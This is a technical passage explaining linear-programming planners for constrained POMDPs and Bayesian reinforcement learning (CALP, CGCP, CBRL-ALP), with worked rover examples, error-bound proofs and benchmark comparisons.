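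The error can go in either direction, and CBEETLE does not calculate its size. A designer can only simulate the finished policy, as Kim and colleagues did. They proposed constraining the projection in future work so that the policy would never exceed the bound. Lee and colleagues reran CBEETLE in 2017 to compare it with a method that uses no polynomials.

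## Approximate linear programming and exactly evaluated controllers, 2015

The 2017 method without polynomials adapts CALP, a planner that Poupart and colleagues published in 2015 for constrained POMDPs with known transition probabilities. CALP returns to the linear program over beliefs and solves it for a finite set of beliefs, whereas CPBVI, the point-based method of Kim and colleagues, used dynamic programming. The solution is a finite-state controller, and solving a system of linear equations then gives the controller's true expected reward and cost.

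### Replacing beliefs outside the set

B̂ denotes the finite set of beliefs. When an agent with a belief in B̂ acts and receives an observation, its new belief usually lies outside B̂, and the restricted program has no variables for it. CALP replaces the new belief with a weighted average of beliefs in B̂ and treats the weights as the probabilities of moving to each of those beliefs.

Such an average always exists if B̂ includes the corner beliefs, each of which assigns probability 1 to a single state. A problem with five hidden states has five corners. (A posterior over unknown transition probabilities has no finite set of corners, so the 2017 method needed a different approximation.)

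Several averages may equal the same belief b. CALP chooses the one whose members lie closest to b, by solving a small linear program for the weights wᵢ:

> minimise Σᵢ wᵢ ‖b − bᵢ‖²
>
> subject to Σᵢ wᵢ bᵢ(s) = b(s) for every s, Σᵢ wᵢ = 1, and wᵢ ≥ 0.

Suppose the ground ahead of a rover is either firm or loose, and a belief is the pair of probabilities that it is firm and that it is loose. Let B̂ contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The belief (0.7, 0.3) equals 0.4 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.5, 0.5), which gives the weights 0.4, 0 and 0.6. It also equals 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1), which gives the weights 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The squared distances from (0.7, 0.3) to the three members of B̂ are 0.18, 0.98 and 0.08, so the weighted distance is 0.12 with the first set of weights and 0.42 with the second. CALP uses the first set because its weighted distance is smaller.

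Write b_ao for the belief that follows b after action a and observation o, and w(b′, b_ao) for the weight of b′ in the average that replaces it. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. For every belief b in B̂, every action a and every observation o, compute b_ao by Bayes' rule and solve the small program for its weights.
2. Combine the weights into approximate transition probabilities, T̃(b′ | b, a) = Σₒ P(o | b, a) w(b′, b_ao).
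3. Solve the linear program for a CMDP, with the beliefs in B̂ as its states and T̃ as its transitions.
4. Read off the policy π(a | b) from the occupancies, as for any CMDP.

Interpolating between beliefs was an established technique for POMDPs without a cost bound. Hauskrecht (2011) proves in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that if the weights are fixed in advance, the interpolated problem is an ordinary decision process whose states are the chosen beliefs. The weights that give the most accurate values depend on the values themselves, so finding them usually requires solving a sequence of such processes. CALP fixes its weights by distance before computing any values, and needs only one large linear program for a given B̂ and bound.

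The preparation still takes work. In the telephone dialogue from the 2011 tests, the corner beliefs alone lead to as many as 560,160 combinations of belief, action and observation in step 1.

### From the solution to a controller

The solution defines a controller with one memory node for each belief in B̂. In the node for b, the agent draws an action from π(a | b). After observing o, it moves to the node for b′ with probability w(b′, b_ao). The agent doesn't update beliefs while it runs, because the designer computes all the weights beforehand. Poupart and colleagues see this as an advantage for smartphones and embedded systems, which have limited computing power.

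Suppose the ground ahead of the rover is equally likely to be firm or loose. The rover's camera reports which it is and is right 70% of the time. The rover then either crosses or takes a detour, and the process ends. Crossing gives a reward of 10 on firm ground and 0 on loose ground. It also wears the wheels, at a cost of 1 on firm ground and 3 on loose ground. The detour gives a reward of 6 and has a cost of 0. Discounting is negligible.

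A report of firm ground leads to the belief (0.7, 0.3), and a report of loose ground to (0.3, 0.7). Only the three beliefs above are available after the report, and their nodes are called Firm, Loose and Even. After a report of firm ground, the controller moves to Firm with probability 0.4 and to Even with probability 0.6. After a report of loose ground, it moves to Loose or Even with the same respective probabilities.

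Suppose the cost bound is high enough not to matter. The best action in Firm is to cross, because the linear program treats the ground there as certainly firm. The detour is better in Even, where crossing would earn 5 on average, and clearly better in Loose. The rover enters Firm with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the program's solution has a value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 and a cost of 0.2.

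These figures are wrong for the actual controller. The rover enters Firm only after a report of firm ground, and these reports are correct 70% of the time. The ground is therefore loose on 30% of visits to Firm, although the node's nominal belief is (1, 0).

### The controller's exact reward and cost

To evaluate the controller correctly, Poupart and colleagues keep track of the node and the true state together. Let y(b, s) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent is in the node for b while the true state is s. These numbers satisfy one linear equation for every pair:

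> y(b′, s′) = δ(b₀, b′) b₀(s′) + γ Σ π(a | b) T(s′ | s, a) Z(o | s′, a) w(b′, b_ao) y(b, s),

where b₀ is the initial belief and the sum runs over all b, s, a and o. The equation has the same form as the balance condition of a CMDP, except that the true state determines the next state and the observation, while the node determines only the action and the next node. The expected reward is then

> Σ y(b, s) π(a | b) R(s, a),

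summed over b, s and a, and the expected cost is the same sum with C in place of R.

In the example, the rover is in Firm on firm ground with probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.14 and in Firm on loose ground with probability 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06. It takes the detour in all other cases. The controller's expected reward is 0.14 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.2, and its expected cost is 0.14 × 1 + 0.06 × 3 = 0.32. The linear program's estimates were 6.8 for the reward and 0.2 for the cost.

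Computing these figures requires no simulation, so they do not vary by chance between runs. However, it requires solving one equation for each combination of node and state, which means nearly 3.8 million equations for the telephone dialogue even if B̂ contains only the corners and the initial belief. Poupart and colleagues solved the equations iteratively, to three significant digits.

An implementation also needs a rule for observations that have probability zero under the nominal belief. Such an observation can arrive when the controller is in the node for a corner belief but the true state is not the one at that corner. Bayes' rule then gives no next belief, so the weights are undefined too.

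### Why the program's value is an upper bound

Poupart and colleagues prove that the value of the restricted program is never below the true optimum. The example suggests why. Suppose a free second reading followed the camera's report of firm ground, moving the rover's belief to (1, 0) with probability 0.4 and to (0.5, 0.5) with probability 0.6. These beliefs average to (0.7, 0.3), the rover's belief before the second reading. The linear program computes the best plan for a rover that receives this extra reading. Free information cannot make the best plan worse, so the program's value is at least the true optimum. The actual controller gets no second reading and tosses a coin with the same odds instead, so its value is lower than the program's.

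The proof uses the dual program, which minimises V(b₀) + cλ over the values V and the multiplier λ on the cost constraint. λ̂ denotes the multiplier in the solution for B̂.

1. Put λ̂ into the dual for all beliefs and minimise over the values alone. Because the dual is a minimisation, fixing the price can only raise the result, which is therefore at least the true optimum.
2. With the price fixed, the problem is a POMDP without a cost bound, in which an action earns R − λ̂C. The expected total of any fixed plan is linear in the belief. The optimal value is the largest of these linear functions, so it is convex.
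3. The value of a convex function at an average of several beliefs is at most the average of its values at those beliefs. Replacing a belief with members of B̂ therefore never lowers the computed value. Hauskrecht derives this for a single round of dynamic programming from Jensen's inequality, and it carries over from round to round.
4. The optimal value on B̂ at the price λ̂ is therefore at least the optimal value on all beliefs at the same price. Adding cλ̂ to both gives the value of the restricted program on one side and, by step 1, at least the true optimum on the other.

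In the example, again without a binding cost bound, the best action at (0.7, 0.3) is to cross, which has an expected value of 7. The interpolated value there is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6. The true optimum is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.5, between the controller's 6.2 and the linear program's 6.8.

Poupart and colleagues describe the value function as piecewise linear and convex. Hauskrecht points out that piecewise linearity holds after any finite number of rounds but need not hold for the optimum over an infinite horizon. The proof needs convexity but not piecewise linearity, and it requires the average to equal exactly the belief it replaces. According to Hauskrecht, using the value of the nearest member of B̂ instead would remove the need for corner beliefs but would not guarantee a bound in either direction.

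### When the controller exceeds the cost bound

If the rover's cost bound is 0.24, the linear program still has the rover cross whenever it is in Firm. The program's solution has a computed cost of 0.2, which satisfies the bound, but the controller's exact cost is 0.32, which exceeds it.

Poupart and colleagues show that the approximate linear program can either underestimate or overestimate the cost. If the cost of every action is the negative of its reward, a program that overestimates the reward underestimates the cost by the same amount. If cost and reward are equal, it overestimates the cost, and the controller uses less of its budget than it could.

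To fix this, they propose solving the program again with an artificial bound ĉ below c, using binary search to find the right ĉ. At each step, the designer solves the linear program and computes the exact cost of the resulting controller. The interpolation weights stay the same throughout. In the example, the search arrives at ĉ = 0.15. The rover then crosses with probability 0.75 when it is in Firm, and the exact cost is 0.75 × 0.32 = 0.24.

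The repaired controller earns 6.15, the most any policy within the bound can earn. Crossing after a report of firm ground earns 1 more than the detour on average and incurs a cost of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, so an allowance of 0.24 adds at most 0.24 / 1.6 = 0.15 to the 6 that the detour earns. The unrepaired controller earned 6.2 only because it exceeded the bound.

The controller's exact reward is a lower bound on the optimum only if the controller respects the cost bound. Poupart and colleagues state in the 2015 paper that it is always a lower bound, so that the optimum lies between it and the program's value. The upper bound must also come from the program with the original c, because with a lower ĉ the program gives an upper bound for a stricter problem.

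The binary search can also fail. Suppose that crossing costs nothing on firm ground and 1 on loose ground, where the rover gets stuck and the process ends. Poupart and colleagues recommend this kind of cost for disasters because the undiscounted expected cost then equals the probability of disaster. The program's solution crosses only in Firm, where the nominal belief rules out loose ground, so its computed cost is zero, but its exact cost is 0.06. If the bound is 0.03, lowering ĉ to zero leaves the controller unchanged, and below zero the program has no solution, so the designer has to improve B̂ instead.

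### Adding beliefs

A regular grid over all possible beliefs would be too large for most problems. With 20 states, the first five regular grids have 20, 210, 1,540, 8,855 and 42,504 points, according to Hauskrecht. Researchers still use grids on smaller problems. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained POMDPs* (2022), for example, combines them with linear programs on five test problems.

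CALP uses its current policy to choose which beliefs to add. It starts with the corners and the initial belief, solves the program and evaluates the controller. Of the beliefs that the policy can reach in one step from any member of B̂, it then adds up to n with the largest interpolation distance, which is the minimum value of the small program for the weights. The loop ends when the program's value exceeds the controller's exact reward by at most a chosen ε.

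In the rover example, the beliefs (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) both have a distance of 0.12. Adding them to B̂ makes interpolation unnecessary. With the original costs and a bound of 0.24, the rover crosses after a report of firm ground with probability 0.3. The program's value and the controller's exact reward are both 6.15, and the exact cost is 0.24. Adding the two beliefs also fixes the problem with the stuck rover. The program now assigns the correct cost of 0.3 to a crossing at (0.7, 0.3) and lowers the probability of crossing there to 0.2, which gives an expected cost of 0.03.

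Poupart and colleagues argue informally that the loop ends with a nearly optimal policy. If it never ended, B̂ would keep gaining reachable beliefs until it had enough to evaluate accurately every policy that the program keeps producing. The program's value and the exact reward would then agree to within ε, which would stop the loop. When the loop stops, the optimum lies between these two values, so the policy's reward is within ε of the optimum.

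The last step again assumes that the controller respects the cost bound, but the stopping rule compares only rewards. In the example with a bound of 0.24, a designer who chose ε = 1 would have stopped in the first round, since 6.8 and 6.2 differ by 0.6, and kept a controller with a cost of 0.32. Running the binary search before each comparison avoids this. The argument also does not establish how many beliefs are needed. The number can be very large, and each additional belief enlarges both the linear program and the system of equations.

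### The comparison with CPBVI

Poupart and colleagues tested CALP against CPBVI on nine problems. Three came from the 2011 paper: the counterexample that requires a randomised policy (toy), the monitoring problem (qcd) and the telephone dialogue (ncity). The other six were standard POMDPs without costs, so they added a cost of 1 for every state-action pair whose reward was at or below a threshold. The bound on cost therefore limits how often the agent receives a low reward.

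Both algorithms ran in Matlab on a machine with 24 cores at 1.2 GHz and 132 GB of memory. Each stopped when its value had converged to three significant digits or after 1,000 seconds, although it could finish the round it had started. The rewards and costs for CPBVI are averages over 1,000 simulations of 1,000 steps, while those for CALP come from the linear equations. The times for CALP include the binary search when it was needed. A dash means that CPBVI found no policy within the bound.

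| Problem | States | Bound | CPBVI cost | CPBVI reward | CALP cost | CALP reward | Upper bound on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| toy | 3 | 0.95 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| qcd | 3 | 0.2 | 0.203 | −0.402 | 0.200 | −0.427 | −0.427 |
| ncity | 1,945 | 0.2 | 0.198 | −2.81 | 0.200 | −2.51 | −2.51 |
| query.s3 | 27 | 53 | – | – | 52.0 | 543 | 551 |
| query.s4 | 81 | 60 | – | – | 51.6 | 547 | 607 |
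| iff | 104 | 4 | 4.01 | −5.03 | 3.99 | 2.87 | 9.93 |
| tiger-grid | 36 | 18 | – | – | 17.8 | 0.000 | 2.49 |
| machine | 256 | 9 | – | – | 7.73 | 58.9 | 65.0 |
| milos-aaai97 | 20 | 10 | – | – | 9.85 | 45.2 | 52.9 |

On the three problems from 2011, the controller's reward equals the upper bound at the reported precision, so CALP found an optimal policy. CALP took 2.1 seconds on the monitoring problem, while CPBVI ran for 1,002 seconds. CPBVI's average reward there was higher, at −0.402, but its margin of error is 0.032 and its average cost is slightly above the allowed limit, so the higher average is not evidence of a better policy. On the telephone dialogue, CALP took 1,123 seconds and CPBVI took 1,263, and CALP's policy needed fewer turns.

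CPBVI found no policy within the bound on five problems. Poupart and colleagues explain that it could not complete enough rounds in 1,000 seconds to plan far enough ahead. This explanation does not fit milos-aaai97, at least with the printed parameters. The discount factor is 0.9 and no action costs more than 1, so every policy has a total discounted cost of at most 10 and satisfies the bound, which is also 10. Either one of the printed numbers is wrong or CPBVI failed for some other reason.

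On the larger problems, the results show more clearly that CALP outperforms CPBVI than how close it comes to the optimum. On query.s4, the controller earned 547 against an upper bound of 607. On iff, CALP improved the reward from −5.03 to 2.87, but the upper bound was 9.93. A poor controller or a loose upper bound could explain such a gap, and the figures do not show which. The repaired rover controller, with its original three beliefs and a bound of 0.24, was already optimal at 6.15, although the program's value was still 6.8.

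The costs on query.s4 and machine are about 14% below their bounds. This gap may be harmless if the best policies for these problems do not need all of the allowed cost. It may also come from the cost overestimation that the 2015 paper describes, which cannot be corrected by a search that only lowers the bound.

### A later comparison on larger mazes

In *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs* (2018), Walraven and Spaan compared CALP with their own planner, CGCP. CGCP's linear program has one variable per policy instead of one per belief and action. CGCP generates policies one at a time by solving POMDPs with a penalty on each unit of cost, and the linear program determines how to mix the policies.

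Walraven and Spaan compared CALP with CGCP on mazes where a robot had ten steps to reach a goal worth 1,000, and the expected number of moves could not exceed a limit between 1 and 4. They adapted CALP to this finite horizon and gave it at least as much computing time as CGCP. Both planners found optimal policies on the two smallest mazes. On the next one, CALP's reward was within about 1% of CGCP's.

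CALP did much worse on the two largest problems. On Maze20, its expected reward was 67.94 with a limit of three moves and 62.01 with a limit of four. Raising the limit cannot lower the optimum, so at least the four-move policy was far from optimal. CGCP earned 159.70 and 182.49 with the same limits. CALP's upper bound was also looser, at about 261 for four moves compared with 197 for CGCP. On Hallway with four moves, CALP earned 88.71 and CGCP 240.16. Walraven and Spaan attribute CALP's trouble with large problems to the number of beliefs in its linear program, and they report that it typically ran out of memory when run without a time limit.

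## Bayesian reinforcement learning by approximate linear programming, 2017

CALP works only if the designer knows the transition probabilities. Lee and colleagues removed this requirement in CBRL-ALP, short for constrained Bayesian reinforcement learning by approximate linear programming. As in 2015, the method chooses a finite set of beliefs B̂, solves one linear program over it, and turns the solution into a finite-state controller. B̂ is now a set of posteriors b over the transition probabilities θ. CBRL-ALP introduces a new way to handle an observation that leads to a posterior outside B̂.

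### Why averages no longer work

The exact averages that Poupart and colleagues used in 2015 depend on corner beliefs. An unknown probability has infinitely many of these, one for every number between 0 and 1, such as certainty that the rover slips with probability exactly 0.2. A finite mixture of corner beliefs puts all its weight on a few isolated values, so it cannot match a posterior that spreads its weight over the whole range.

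Mixing ordinary posteriors fails for a different reason. Suppose the only unknown is the rover's slip probability p. A Dirichlet distribution with two counts is a Beta distribution, so the posterior is Beta(m, n), where m is the count for slips and n is the count for successful crossings. Beta(1, 1) has the constant density 1, Beta(2, 1) has the density 2p, and Beta(1, 2) has the density 2(1 − p). Half of 2p plus half of 2(1 − p) is 1, so the uniform prior is an average of the two posteriors that can follow it. At every later stage, the current posterior is likewise the average of its possible successors, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

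A learning agent needs the reverse, because its counts only go up. After two slips the density is 3p², which no weighted average of 1, 2p and 2(1 − p) can equal, because none of them has a p² term. A larger B̂ only postpones the problem, since any finite set has a largest total count and one more observation exceeds it. Lee and colleagues saw no straightforward way to build an arbitrary Dirichlet distribution from finitely many others, so they dropped the requirement that the replacement equal the original.

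### Moving to a nearby posterior

CBRL-ALP replaces the exact posterior with a randomly chosen member of B̂ that lies close to it. Lee and colleagues call this a "slip" to a nearby belief. It is called a "belief slip" here to distinguish it from wheel slip on the rover.

Let b_sas′ be the exact posterior after a transition from s to s′ under action a, starting from b. Its distance from a member b′ of B̂ is the L1 distance, the integral of |b′(θ) − b_sas′(θ)| over all θ, which ranges from 0 for identical densities to 2 for densities that do not overlap. The set B̂ must cover its own successors, in the sense that every b_sas′ reached from a member of B̂ has at least one member within distance ε. The probability of a belief slip to b′ is then

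> W(b′ | b_sas′) = κ K(b′, b_sas′) if the distance is at most ε, and 0 otherwise,

where K is a measure of similarity and κ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For K, Lee and colleagues used

> K(b′, b) = exp(−d(b′, b) / 2σ²), with d(b′, b) = ½ [KL(b′ ‖ b) + KL(b ‖ b′)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of two densities, with the average taken under the first density. It depends on their order, so d averages the divergences in both orders. The width σ controls how quickly the weight falls off with distance.

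The whole algorithm has five steps:

1. Choose B̂, including the prior b₀.
2. For every b in B̂ and every s, a and s′, add 1 to the count n(s, a, s′) to obtain b_sas′, and compute its weights W.
3. Combine the weights with the predicted probability of each transition, T̂(s′, b′ | s, b, a) = P(s′ | s, b, a) W(b′ | b_sas′).
4. Solve the linear program for a CMDP, with the pairs (s, b) of visible state and posterior as its states and T̂ as its transitions.
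5. Normalise the occupancies into a policy, π(a | s, b) = y(s, b, a) / Σₐ′ y(s, b, a′).

The linear program has |S| × |B̂| × |A| unknowns, or 500 for the five-state chain with 50 posteriors. A single constraint bounds the total cost from the start. CBEETLE had to store an admissible cost with every sampled point because it built its plans backwards from separate points. CBRL-ALP does not need these stored costs because the program divides the permitted cost among all state-posterior pairs at once.

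Earlier work had already applied linear programming to Bayesian reinforcement learning without a cost bound. Castro and Precup (2007), in *Using Linear Programming for Bayesian Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, sampled finite trajectories from the infinite tree of possible futures and solved a linear program for the values of the sampled nodes. According to Ross, Pineau and colleagues, who review this and other planners, the method takes the values at the edge of the sampled tree from Q-learning, which estimates action values directly from experience. CBRL-ALP does not need edge values because every successor leads back into B̂.

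### Running the controller

The output is the pair (π, W), which forms a controller with |S| × |B̂| nodes. The agent starts in the node (s₀, b₀) and repeats four operations:

1. Draw an action a from π(a | s, b).
2. Take the action and observe the next state s′.
3. Draw b′ from the weights W(b′ | b_sas′).
4. Move to the node (s′, b′).

The designer computes both tables in advance, so at run time the agent needs only table look-ups and two random draws per step. By comparison, an agent using BEETLE has to keep its own counts, as Poupart and colleagues describe, and the procedure of Kim and colleagues adds a small linear program for each choice of action. However, the table is large. With 50 posteriors, the chain needs 250 nodes and the maze, which has 264 states, needs 13,200.

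Building nodes from posteriors also avoids a difficulty with Duff's earlier approach. Duff used gradient descent to search for the best controller of a limited size, repeatedly adjusting its probabilities to improve its value. Ross, Pineau and colleagues point out that this assumes a good form for the controller is already known. In CBRL-ALP, the designer chooses the posteriors and the linear program supplies the actions.

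In 2015, CALP computed the exact reward and cost of its controller by tracking the node and the hidden state together, and it tightened the cost bound if the cost was too high. CBRL-ALP omits this check and reports only the reward and cost from the linear program, which are based on the approximate transitions T̂. The check would need an equation for every possible θ, so it cannot be reused unchanged. A designer could sample values of θ from the prior, solve |S| × |B̂| linear equations for each, and average the results. Lee and colleagues instead tested their controllers by simulation.

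### One update by hand

The 2017 paper has no worked numerical example, so the following independent illustration applies its formulas to the rover's sandy slope. The slip probability is the only unknown, B̂ contains Beta(1, 1), Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 2), ε is 0.8 and σ is 0.5.

Suppose the controller is in a node for Beta(2, 1), which gives a slip probability of 2/3. If the rover slips again, the exact posterior is Beta(3, 1), which is not in B̂. With σ = 0.5, the similarity is exp(−2d).

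| Member of B̂ | L1 distance from Beta(3, 1) | d | Similarity | Weight W | Predicted slip probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 1) | 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.846 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.77 | 0.667 | 0.264 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Beta(1, 2) | 1.26 | – | – | 0 | 0.33 |

Beta(1, 2) is too far away to receive any weight. The controller therefore stays at Beta(2, 1) with probability 0.76 and returns to Beta(1, 1) with probability 0.24. Its average prediction is 0.76 × 0.67 + 0.24 × 0.50, or about 0.63.

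After the second slip, an exact learner would assign probability 0.75 to another slip. The controller's average prediction has instead fallen below the 0.67 it started from. At best, the controller stays at the same node and does not record the second slip, and at worst it loses its record of the first slip as well.

CALP's averages cannot distort a prediction in this way because they equal the original belief exactly, so the predicted probabilities are right on average at each replacement. The 2015 proof that the program's value is an upper bound depends on this equality, which CBRL-ALP lacks, so the proof does not apply to CBRL-ALP.

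The loss persists with more experience. After 100 slips in a row, an exact learner with the same uniform prior predicts another slip with probability 101/102, or 0.99. The controller is still at Beta(2, 1) or Beta(1, 1), and its average prediction is 0.62. Ross, Pineau and colleagues note that an exact posterior converges to the true parameters if the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of them. A controller with finitely many posteriors generally lacks this property.

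### When the exact posterior is already in B̂

The formula for W also gives weight to other beliefs when the updated belief is already in B̂ and needs no approximation. Starting from Beta(1, 1), one slip gives Beta(2, 1), which is in B̂. However, Beta(1, 1) is only 0.5 away, so its similarity is exp(−0.5) = 0.61, compared with 1 for the exact match. The controller therefore moves to Beta(2, 1) with probability 0.62 and stays at Beta(1, 1) with probability 0.38, as if the slip had not occurred.

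Suppose the policy crosses the slope at Beta(1, 1) and takes the detour at Beta(2, 1). After its first slip, the rover then tries the slope again on the next journey with probability 0.38, whereas the earlier two-node controller, with nodes Bold and Cautious, could never slip twice. A detour provides no new evidence about the slope, so the exact posterior stays at Beta(2, 1), but the formula still gives Beta(1, 1) a weight of 0.38. On average, the rover returns to the slope after fewer than three journeys.

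The linear program includes these moves when it optimizes π, but it treats each one as a real change in the slip probability. After a single slip and a return to Beta(1, 1), it uses 0.5 as the probability that the next crossing fails, although the evidence so far implies 0.67. If slipping has a cost, the program underestimates the cost of that crossing.

A smaller ε would help in this example. With ε = 0.4, only the nearest member qualifies in every case. Beta(2, 1) stays unchanged, and Beta(3, 1) moves to Beta(2, 1) with certainty. The belief still does not record the second slip, but it retains the first. The smallest ε that works for this B̂ is about 0.38, the distance from Beta(2, 2) to its nearest member, Beta(1, 1).

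Lee and colleagues give no value of ε for their experiments, and the formula they state for the experimental weights has no cut-off. If they applied this formula to all of B̂, the second slip in the example would lead with probability 0.02 to Beta(1, 2), the posterior for a rover that has crossed once and never slipped.

An earlier method used the nearest-member rule from the start. Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, in *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs*, studied agents that know neither their current state nor the probabilities that govern transitions and observations. They proved that, for a given tolerance, an agent can ignore all posteriors with more than a certain number of observations. When a count exceeds the limit, a projection replaces the counts with the closest permitted ones. The projection leaves permitted counts unchanged, so the agent keeps what it has learned until it reaches the limit.

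The limit is high, though. For five fully observable states, with rewards of at most 10, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 1 in value for each replacement, Ross and colleagues' formula allows about 100,000 observations for each state-action pair. They expected the resulting finite model to be intractable in practice and planned online instead. By contrast, CBRL-ALP uses a set small enough to solve and much less memory.

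### How many posteriors there are

With one unknown slip probability, there are t + 1 possible posteriors after t attempts. Over 50 steps, counting the prior, this gives 1 + 2 + … + 51 = 1,326 posteriors. A linear program could include all of them for a small problem such as the chain.

With m unknown slip probabilities there are 2m counts, and each step adds 1 to one of them. The number of posteriors within t steps is the binomial coefficient

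> (t + 2m)! / (t! (2m)!),

provided the agent can try any action at any time. For 50 steps this gives 316,251 posteriors with two unknowns and about 1.9 billion with four. For long runs the number grows roughly as t to the power 2m. If all transitions in the chain are unknown, its 50 counts give an upper limit of about 10²⁹, although many combinations are impossible because each transition has to begin where the last one ended.

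Lee and colleagues sampled these posteriors instead of enumerating them. They ran a uniformly random policy in the environment for 50 steps and used the resulting posteriors as B̂. They also kept the number of unknowns small by using the tied and semi priors from the earlier tests. The semi prior has two unknowns in the chain, five in the maze and four in a new test, a grid world with a cliff.

With one unknown, a 50-step run visits one posterior for each total count, so B̂ contains about 4% of the 1,326 posteriors. Which posteriors it contains depends on the environment used for the run. If that environment had the chain's true slip probability of 0.2, the final posterior would usually be near Beta(11, 41). B̂ would then be concentrated on posteriors suited to the test, even though the prior b₀ is uninformative.

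The same B̂ would work badly for an agent in a chain where the slip probability is 0.5. The agent's exact posterior after 50 steps would be near Beta(26, 26), whose L1 distance from Beta(11, 41) is close to the maximum of 2. The controller could satisfy the coverage condition at each step and still never get near Beta(26, 26). From Beta(11, 41), for example, a slip leads to Beta(12, 41). The two are only 0.21 apart, so a belief slip back to Beta(11, 41) counts as a small error. Many such errors add up to a large difference, because ε limits the distance moved in one belief slip but not the distance between the controller's node and the exact posterior.

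Forgetting does less harm once the controller has accumulated many observations. Beta(11, 41) reflects ten slips in 50 attempts, and Beta(9, 33) reflects eight in 40. With σ = 0.5, and if ε permits the move, Beta(9, 33) receives 98% of the weight of an exact match with Beta(11, 41), so a controller can lose ten observations in one step almost as easily as it can keep them. The predicted slip probability rises only from 0.212 to 0.214, but the agent becomes less certain and will react more strongly to the next few observations.

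### Continuous states

Both the counts and the linear program assume finitely many states. To handle a continuous problem, Lee and colleagues replaced the Dirichlet model and reduced the states to a finite set. Their example is the cart-pole, in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright. The state x consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two actions push the cart left or right. The cost at each step is the cart's distance from the centre.

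They model the next state as a linear function of the current one plus random noise:

> xₜ₊₁ = Aₐ (xₜ, 1) + noise, with noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix Vₐ.

The extra 1 allows for a constant term. For each action a, the matrix Aₐ has 20 entries and the symmetric matrix Vₐ has 10 distinct entries, so there are 60 unknown numbers. A linear model is reasonable because the pole counts as fallen at 12 degrees, and up to that point the sine of the angle differs from the angle itself by less than 1%.

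The prior for Aₐ is a matrix-normal distribution, which is a normal distribution over the entries of a matrix. The prior for Vₐ is an inverse-Wishart distribution, a standard choice for covariance matrices. Like Dirichlet priors, these distributions keep their form after an observation, so the agent can compute each new posterior from a formula.

The construction then goes as follows:

1. Take random actions to collect 10,000 states, and use K-means clustering to reduce them to 256 representatives. K-means sorts points into groups so that each lies close to the average of its group.
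2. Run the system for 100 steps and record the posterior at every tenth step, which gives a B̂ of about ten members.
3. For each representative state, posterior and action, compute the predictive density of the next state, averaged over the posterior for Aₐ and Vₐ. Evaluate it at the 256 representatives and rescale the results so that they sum to 1.
4. Compute the weights W with the same similarity measure as before, now with σ = 1, and solve the linear program.

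The program adds a second approximation to the belief slips by treating the system as if it jumped between 256 fixed points, each standing for about 39 of the collected states on average. Random actions determine where these points lie, so the grid may be coarse in regions that a skilled controller would visit often. The posteriors cover at most 100 steps of experience, while the test runs lasted 10,000 steps.

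With ten posteriors, the controller has 2,560 nodes and the linear program has 5,120 unknowns, but T̂ has about 13 million entries. On a single processor, Lee and colleagues needed 105 minutes to compute T̂ and 0.3 minutes to solve the program. They expected graphics processors to compute T̂ faster because its entries are easy to compute in parallel.

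## What the 2017 error bound guarantees

CBRL-ALP replaces exact posteriors with nearby members of B̂, and Lee and colleagues prove a limit on the error this causes. Let V*(c) be the highest expected reward that any policy can earn in the exact learning problem within the cost bound c, and let V̂*(c) be the optimal value of the approximate linear program. Their main theorem states that

> |V*(c) − V̂*(c)| ≤ γ (τ(1 − γ) + Cmax) Rmax ε / (τ (1 − γ)³).

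Rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, costs lie between 0 and Cmax, τ is the slack in the cost bound, and ε is the coverage of B̂. The error bound is proportional to ε, so a dense enough B̂ would make the program's value as accurate as desired. However, 1 − γ is 0.01 or 0.05 in the 2017 experiments, and dividing by its cube makes the error bound very large.

### Nearby posteriors have nearby values

The proof starts with a problem that has no cost bound. The value of a fixed plan at a posterior b is the average of its expected total reward α(θ) under b. Since α(θ) is never larger than Rmax / (1 − γ) in absolute value, replacing b with a posterior b̂ at distance ε changes this average by at most Rmax / (1 − γ) times ε. This holds for every plan, so it also holds for the optimal values:

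> |V(s, b) − V(s, b̂)| ≤ Rmax ε / (1 − γ).

In 2007 Hsu, Lee and Rong, in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, had given the same inequality for ordinary POMDPs.

With two journeys left and a uniform prior over the slip probability, the rover's best expected total is 11.08. One successful crossing moves the posterior a distance of 0.5 from this prior. If two journeys still remained after that update, the best expected total would be 13.5, which is 2.42 higher. No plan can earn more than 20 on two journeys, so the inequality allows a difference of up to 20 × 0.5 = 10. If rewards are never negative, half this limit is enough. Subtracting 10 from α then reduces its largest absolute value from 20 to 10, and the difference between the averages stays the same because both posteriors have a total probability of 1. The same step halves every later limit in the proof.

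### The error from repeated replacements

Let e be the largest difference between the exact and the approximate optimal value at any pair (s, b) with b in B̂. When the program looks one step ahead, it uses the value of a posterior up to ε away from the right one, which adds an error of at most Rmax ε / (1 − γ). That value may itself be wrong by e. Discounting multiplies both errors by γ, so

> e ≤ γ (Rmax ε / (1 − γ) + e), and therefore e ≤ γ Rmax ε / (1 − γ)².

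Hsu and colleagues obtained the same expression, plus a term for cutting off the tree at a finite depth. Their result applies to a tree search that saves time by reusing the value of an earlier belief within distance ε of the current one.

Lee and colleagues' statement of this theorem requires every possible posterior to have a member of B̂ within distance ε. No finite B̂ satisfies this for ε below 1. After many observations, posteriors concentrated around different slip probabilities hardly overlap, so the distance between them approaches 2. There are infinitely many such posteriors, and a single member of B̂ cannot be within ε of two of them. However, the proof needs only the weaker condition from the construction of W, that B̂ covers the immediate successors of its own members.

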